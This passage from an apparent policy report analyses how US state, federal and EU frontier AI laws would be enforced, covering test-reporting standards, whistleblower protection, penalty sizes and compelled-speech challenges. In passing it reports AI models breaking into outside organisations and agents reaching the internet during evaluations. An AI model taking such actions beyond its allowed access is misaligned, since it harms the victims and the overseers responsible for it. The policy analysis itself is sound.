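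STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its checklist covers the threat the test addresses, how testers built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's ability, the results, the comparison with humans, and the conclusions. The table compares parts of the checklist with the July bill's requirements for an IVO's regular report.

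| What an official needs to know | IVO report, July FRONTIER Act | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and active safeguards | Only as part of scope and methods | On the checklist |
| How testers drew out the model's ability | Only as part of methods | On the checklist |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | Not specified | On the checklist |
| Comparison with human performance | Not specified | On the checklist, or an explanation and an alternative |
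| What result would disprove the conclusion | Not specified | On the checklist |
| Disagreements over what the results mean | Only if leaving them out would omit material information | On the checklist |
| Limits on the evaluator's access | Required | Not on the checklist |
| Weaknesses and corrective actions | Required | Not on the checklist |

Each covers much of what the other lacks, and the Under Secretary could combine them through the regulations on assessments. STREAM also has developers leave dangerous details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which adds a statement to the report. Readers would then at least know that someone competent had seen the missing material.

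McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation itself. A complete report can therefore still describe a poor test. STREAM was also written for benchmarks, so officials would need other standards for experiments with human volunteers, reviews of monitoring systems and interviews with staff.

An IVO's lead assessor must sign the report and certify that it is accurate and omits nothing material. To act on the report, officials also need to know which model is dangerous, who has it, and which safeguard would reduce the danger. An emergency order must describe the source of the danger with reasonable particularity, so a finding that biological safeguards "need improvement" gives the Secretary of Commerce little to put in one.

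If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the danger, a final emergency order must include a technical assessment that applies them. If an IVO had used only its own methods, the government would have to run new tests in the roughly six weeks before a provisional order lapsed. The licensing rules could prevent this by requiring IVOs to run the published tests as well as their own.

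## Enforcing the duties

A regulator cannot punish a developer for hiding a test result unless it learns that the result exists. If no incident report arrives, officials cannot tell whether there was no incident or the developer failed to report one. The evidence is in the developer's logs, and most of the people who could interpret it work for the developer.

Research on corporate fraud gives a rough idea of how much wrongdoing stays hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to scrutinise the old accounts. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales compared the frauds exposed at those companies with those exposed elsewhere, and estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American companies are normally detected. The share of hidden AI test results that are detected could well be lower, because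 they leave no trace in a company's published accounts.

### How a hidden finding comes to light

Victims sometimes notice an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. A dangerous test result has not yet harmed anyone, so there is no victim to reveal it.

An evaluator with access to the logs has a better chance of finding violations. The July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives a licensed evaluator (IVO) that access. It also lets the IVO refer violations to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have opted in, but only violations of the bill's section on independent verification. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an IVO that found an unreported theft of model weights could describe it in its next report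 to the Under Secretary but would have no express authority to tell prosecutors. Congress could fix this by extending the referral clause to the whole act.

Documents can reveal an old finding if the developer has kept them. Under the July bill, very large developers and IVOs must keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for five years. The bill has no general rule for keeping test results or logs, so a developer could delete a result that it never showed the IVO. The five-year rule is also missing from the list of duties that carry a penalty. The list does include the subsection just before it, which only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and requires nothing of developers. This looks like a lettering mistake, but as written, a developer could destroy the files without being fined under the penalty clause.

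Old documents may also surface after the deadline for seeking a penalty has passed. DuPont's blood tests took twenty years to reach the EPA. Federal law generally gives the government five years to seek a civil penalty, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that the period runs from the violation, even if the government could not have known about it. FRONTIER treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so the government could probably still collect for the most recent five years. SB 53 has no daily rule, and California's usual limit for collecting a statutory penalty is one year. A developer that hid an incident for long enough might therefore escape the penalty, unless a court counted the year from discovery.

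### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees are often the best source of information about violations. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the SEC. In health care, where a federal law pays whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent.

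California has the most detailed protection for AI staff. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the claim. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that whistleblowers can bring their own lawsuits and recover their legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send whistleblowers monthly updates, and show the reports to directors every quarter.

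The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not include a programmer who happens to see an agent reach the internet. It does not cover contractors. The act protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not list the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of the law, but it helps less when a danger breaks no law. An OpenAI employee who had told the Office of Emergency Services about the agents' message board in June would have had a weak claim to protection, because the office later decided that even the intrusion was not reportable.

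Illinois will require anonymous internal reporting channels and ban retaliation from 2028, according to the National Law Review. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* adds that the act amends the state's general whistleblower law to cover good-faith reports of violations. New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and subcontractors, but the March 2026 amendments removed the whole section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Staff in New York can still rely on the state's labour law, which protects employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In August 2026, the EU extended its whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act.

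The July FRONTIER bill has no whistleblower section. The June draft had one, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes as protecting employees and independent contractors who gave information about any violation of federal law related to AI. Members of the public, including a developer's staff, could report an incident through the July bill's confidential channel, but the bill would give no remedy to an employee whom the developer then identified and dismissed. The section may have been dropped because Representative Obernolte sponsors a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act. That bill went to committee in May 2025, and Broadband Breakfast found in late November 2026 that the committee had not yet held a markup, the session in which members debate and amend a bill.

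The July bill might also weaken California's protection indirectly. It would bar state laws on reporting by developers, so the ban on retaliation would probably survive. But much of what an employee can now report as a violation of SB 53 would no longer be one, because federal law would displace the underlying duty. The employee would then have to rely on the other ground for protected reporting, a substantial danger to the public.

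None of these AI laws provides financial rewards for whistleblowers. The SEC pays them 10 to 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million, so a $30 million penalty would yield $3 million to $9 million. An engineer's shares in a leading laboratory may be worth more. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company cancel the vested shares of departing staff who criticised it. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists published them, and said it had never used them. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures.

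### The incentive not to look

Whistleblowers and logs cannot reveal the result of a test that was never run. In 2009 the *New York Times* reporter Michael Moss found that many large American slaughterhouses would sell only to grinders that agreed not to test the meat for *E. coli* on arrival. A positive test could have led to a recall reaching well beyond that one buyer. Everyone in the chain had a legal duty to act on contamination, and not testing was the easiest way to avoid that duty.

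A developer can likewise have a financial reason not to test if its duty to report starts only once it knows of a reportable capability. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a test will reveal such a capability, and that reporting one would cost it $100 million in delayed sales. Running the test then has an expected cost of $20 million, while skipping it costs nothing. Developers also have reasons to test, such as avoiding a disaster with their own product.

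Requiring the test changes the developer's calculation because a missing test is much easier to detect than a hidden result. If an auditor notices nine missing tests in ten, a penalty above about $22 million ($20 million ÷ 0.9) makes skipping the test unprofitable on average. Hiding a bad result saves the developer the full $100 million, so if only one hidden result in ten is discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter it. At FRONTIER's maximum of $1 million a day, a penalty would take just over three weeks to reach $22 million and nearly three years to reach $1 billion.

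Mandatory testing therefore works best when the evaluator sees the results as they come in, so the developer has no chance to hide them. The July bill could support this for the largest companies, because the Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements for safety frameworks to name the tests and specify when in training developers must run them. New York's new office has wide rulemaking power, which Cooley notes includes considering additional reporting requirements, so it could ask for a dated list of every dangerous-capability test. A developer could still comply by testing badly, so the requirements would have to cover effort as well as dates.

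Another remedy is to hold a developer responsible for what it should have known. The July bill's reasonable-belief standard does not go that far, because a developer can still put off looking for the facts. Courts already treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Spending little on monitoring would not be enough to meet that test.

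A "should have known" rule would cover that company. OpenAI had not used its monitors on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach, so a regulator could argue that it should have known sooner. The case against Anthropic would be harder to make, because it reviewed only a sample of its transcripts and nobody had set a standard for how many were enough. The rule would also work poorly for setting reporting deadlines, since a company cannot meet a deadline if a judge decides years later when it began. It would work better as a ground for penalties, with the deadline still running from actual facts. The EU does something similar by allowing fines for negligent as well as intentional breaches.

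### Credit for reporting and protection from lawsuits

Daily penalties can discourage a developer that has already missed its deadline from coming forward. Suppose a company has hidden an incident for 200 days. If it confesses, it faces a penalty of up to $200 million. If it stays silent, it faces perhaps a one-in-ten chance of the same penalty, or an expected penalty of $20 million. Silence looks cheaper unless the company expects confessing to reduce the penalty by more than 90 per cent.

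Under the EPA's audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days of discovery and corrects it, normally within 60 days, can avoid the entire punitive part of the penalty. If companies could still get this reduction after reporting late, they would have no need to report on time. The July FRONTIER text has no such policy. It sets only maximum penalties, so courts could reduce the penalty for a developer that reports its own violation, but the developer's lawyers could not promise the board a reduction.

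Developers also worry that a report will be used as evidence against them. The 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure bars the use of a company's report as evidence in court, but leaves the company's underlying records available to people who sue it. FRONTIER omits this protection, though adding it would do victims little harm. Hugging Face, for example, could still demand OpenAI's logs, while OpenAI's engineers could write a frank first notice without lawyers removing useful details. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act goes further by restricting governments' own use of a report to punish the company that filed it. That is harder to justify for a serious incident, because a prompt report would protect a developer from the consequences of gross carelessness.

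### Penalties and who may sue

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
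| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: reporting, audits and most duties towards IVOs | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: registration | $10,000 a day | The same |
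| FRONTIER Act, July text: breaking an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day; for wilful breaches, up to 10 years in prison | US Attorney General |

New York's original act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendments cut both by 90%. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act's penalties would be about twice as severe as FRONTIER's, at up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

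SB 53 and the New York State Senate's amended text require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their penalties apply only to large ones. A developer with less than $500 million in yearly revenue could therefore ignore the duty without penalty under either act. FRONTIER's penalties for failing to report apply to developers of every size.

State attorneys general are a useful backup if a federal administration does not want to act, but the July bill gives them a limited role. If the US Attorney General sues a developer, states cannot start their own suits over the same violations and must pause any they have begun. They can resume only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could sue it, settle for a small sum in a binding judgment, and so end the states' cases. Congress could prevent this by letting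 the states object before a judge approves the settlement.

Victims cannot sue under New York's or Illinois's act, and California leaves penalties to its attorney general, but victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims. The SAFE draft would go further, according to Hashim and colleagues, by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that liability applies regardless of what the developer knew, it would also weaken the incentive to avoid looking for faults, because a company that would have to pay for the damage anyway has good reason to find the fault first.

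### What "knowingly" and "good faith" excuse

The July bill forbids a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in a transparency report. It excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. This exception adds little, since someone who knows a statement is false can hardly make it in good faith.

California and New York have stricter rules. They forbid developers from making any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, whether in a formal report or a press interview, even if the developer doesn't know the statement is false or misleading. Their exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith therefore matters more. Because a statement must meet both conditions, a careless developer breaks the rule even if it meant no harm.

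Suppose a company announces that its tests found no sign that a model could help make a pathogen, after running three short tests with poor prompts. In California the company would have to show that the announcement was reasonable, although SB 53 does not specify who carries the burden of proof. Under FRONTIER the government would have to prove that the company knew it was giving a false impression. The tester may have known how weak the tests were but not seen the announcement, while the person who wrote it may have believed it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew, but other courts have been reluctant to do so. Congress could settle the question by requiring a named executive to check the claim with the testers and sign it.

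The knowledge requirement doesn't apply to late incident reports. A developer that honestly but wrongly decides an event is not reportable still breaks the July bill's deadline once it has the facts. It can ask a court for a lower penalty, but good faith is not a formal defence.

### The price of a report 30 days late

Under the July FRONTIER text, the maximum penalty for filing a report 30 days late is $30 million. Assuming the government discovers one such breach in ten, the expected penalty is $3 million. If it discovered about one in three, the rate Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated for corporate fraud, the expected penalty would be $10 million. Under SB 53, the same late report is a single violation, so the maximum penalty is $1 million and the expected penalty is $100,000 if one breach in ten is discovered.

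In its securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The maximum penalty of $30 million is 0.18 per cent of that quarter's revenue, and the company earns that amount in about four hours. It earns the expected penalty of $3 million in less than half an hour.

The value of releasing a model on time could be much larger. If a new model raised a company's revenue by 5 per cent, each day's delay would cost about $9.2 million in sales, or roughly $277 million over 30 days. If half of that remained after computing costs, the company would gain about $139 million by avoiding the delay. Even if it were certain to be caught and received the maximum penalty, it would lose only about a fifth of that gain. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the penalty would have to be about $46 million a day to cancel the expected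 gain.

This comparison usually exaggerates the temptation to hide an incident. A report under the July bill does not by itself stop a release, so a developer gains by hiding an incident only if it expects officials or customers to react. Discovery would also bring lawsuits, hearings and lost business, which could cost far more than the fine. But officials most need to hear about the incidents that a developer expects to provoke a strong reaction.

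A penalty based on turnover is more likely to matter to a company of this size. If a developer earned $17 billion in every quarter of a year, the EU's maximum penalty of 3 per cent would be about $2 billion. FRONTIER's daily penalty would take more than five and a half years to reach that amount. The EU uses the previous year's turnover, so its maximum lags behind a fast-growing company's current turnover. Personal penalties could also help. Under the July bill, prison is possible only for wilfully breaking an emergency order, and a manager who deliberately held back an incident report would face no personal penalty.

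### Clinical trials: a deadline that anyone can check

American clinical trials show how well organisations meet a statutory deadline when almost anyone can see a breach. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summary results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on its main outcome. Sponsors can delay this in some cases, for example while regulators consider a new drug. A sponsor that ignores a notice from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for 30 days can be fined up to $10,000 a day.

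Compliance was poor from the start. Monique Anderson and colleagues studied 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably subject to the law. Sponsors reported results for 13.4 per cent of them within a year of the trial ending. Officials then wrote a detailed rule, which took effect in January 2017 and removed much of the doubt about which trials were covered.

For a 2020 study in the *Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre downloaded the register every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due under the new rule.

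| Outcome by September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted within the one-year deadline | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The median delay from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-industry sponsors outside the US government. Sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. DeVito and colleagues also ran a public website that named each overdue trial, but the compliance rate did not improve after July 2018. They found no sign that the government had fined anyone.

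A later audit found similar problems among government-funded trials. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with results due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had reported results for 35 on time and 12 late, and had not reported results for the other 25. NIH had taken little action and continued to fund new work by researchers whose results were missing.

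The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron, more than three years after the first results were due under the new rule. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful of these notices and had not collected a fine. It had also sent dozens of preliminary letters. Most recipients then posted their results, evidently in response, but the agency wrote to very few sponsors.

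Frontier developers should do better than the trial sponsors, who reported 41 per cent of results on time. There are only a few frontier developers, most have large legal departments, and the sponsors most like them had the best record. But the trial deadline was much easier to enforce than a deadline for reporting AI incidents, because sponsors had declared the completion date on a public register and anyone could work out when results were due. Even so, more than half were late or missing. A new Under Secretary could avoid the FDA's mistake cheaply by sending an automatic letter the day after a quarterly summary or audit is due and publishing the names of companies that do not answer. This would show developers early on that someone checks whether they meet their deadlines, though it would not reveal hidden incidents.

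### Enforcement under frontier AI laws so far

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties had not yet begun, and the European Commission had been able to fine model developers for only four months. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion relies on older laws.

The best-known allegation of a breach came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside government. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

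The group could make this case because the framework and the safety report on the model were both public. It could not take the case to court, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Even the attorney general would first have to persuade a court of what OpenAI had promised. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", but SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to inspect a company's files. In practice, verification depends on the general subpoena power of the attorney general.

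### Compelled speech and other constitutional objections

Developers could also challenge the reporting duties in court under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can usually require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. Courts demand a much stronger justification for a law that makes a company give opinions on a disputed subject.

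Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California help the industry. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children. Businesses would have given those assessments to the state in confidence, so a state cannot assume that courts will uphold a reporting duty because the reports are kept secret.

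A developer could argue that a safety framework is similar, because the developer has to give a view in it on whether its product might one day kill more than 50 people, which experts disagree about. California could reply that the earlier laws targeted decisions about what other people may say or read, while SB 53 concerns a product's hazards, much like the safety data that chemical and drug companies have filed for decades. It could add that each company writes its own framework and so does not have to adopt the state's opinion. The state's argument seems stronger, but it is not certain to win, particularly on the duty to publish assessments of risks that nobody can measure well.

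Requirements to report incidents are much easier to defend, because the date of a theft and a short description of what was stolen are facts that the government clearly needs. A rule requiring only scores, numbers of runs and comparison groups would also be easier to defend than one requiring a judgement about danger.

The federal government may bring such challenges itself. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump specifically asked the Commerce Department to look for those that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The same argument could be used against FRONTIER, since the amendment binds Congress too.

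The closest test so far is a challenge to a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling is only preliminary, and a summary of training data is more factual than a forecast of catastrophe.

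Inspections raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that when officials demand a business's records, the business must normally have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The Court noted that it had exempted only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. SAFE's government evaluators, who would work inside the companies, are more exposed to this objection than private IVOs hired by the developer. However, a court might treat an IVO doing compulsory work as an agent of the state. Congress could reduce the risk by letting a developer take a disputed demand to a judge within a few days, while requiring it to preserve the records in the meantime.
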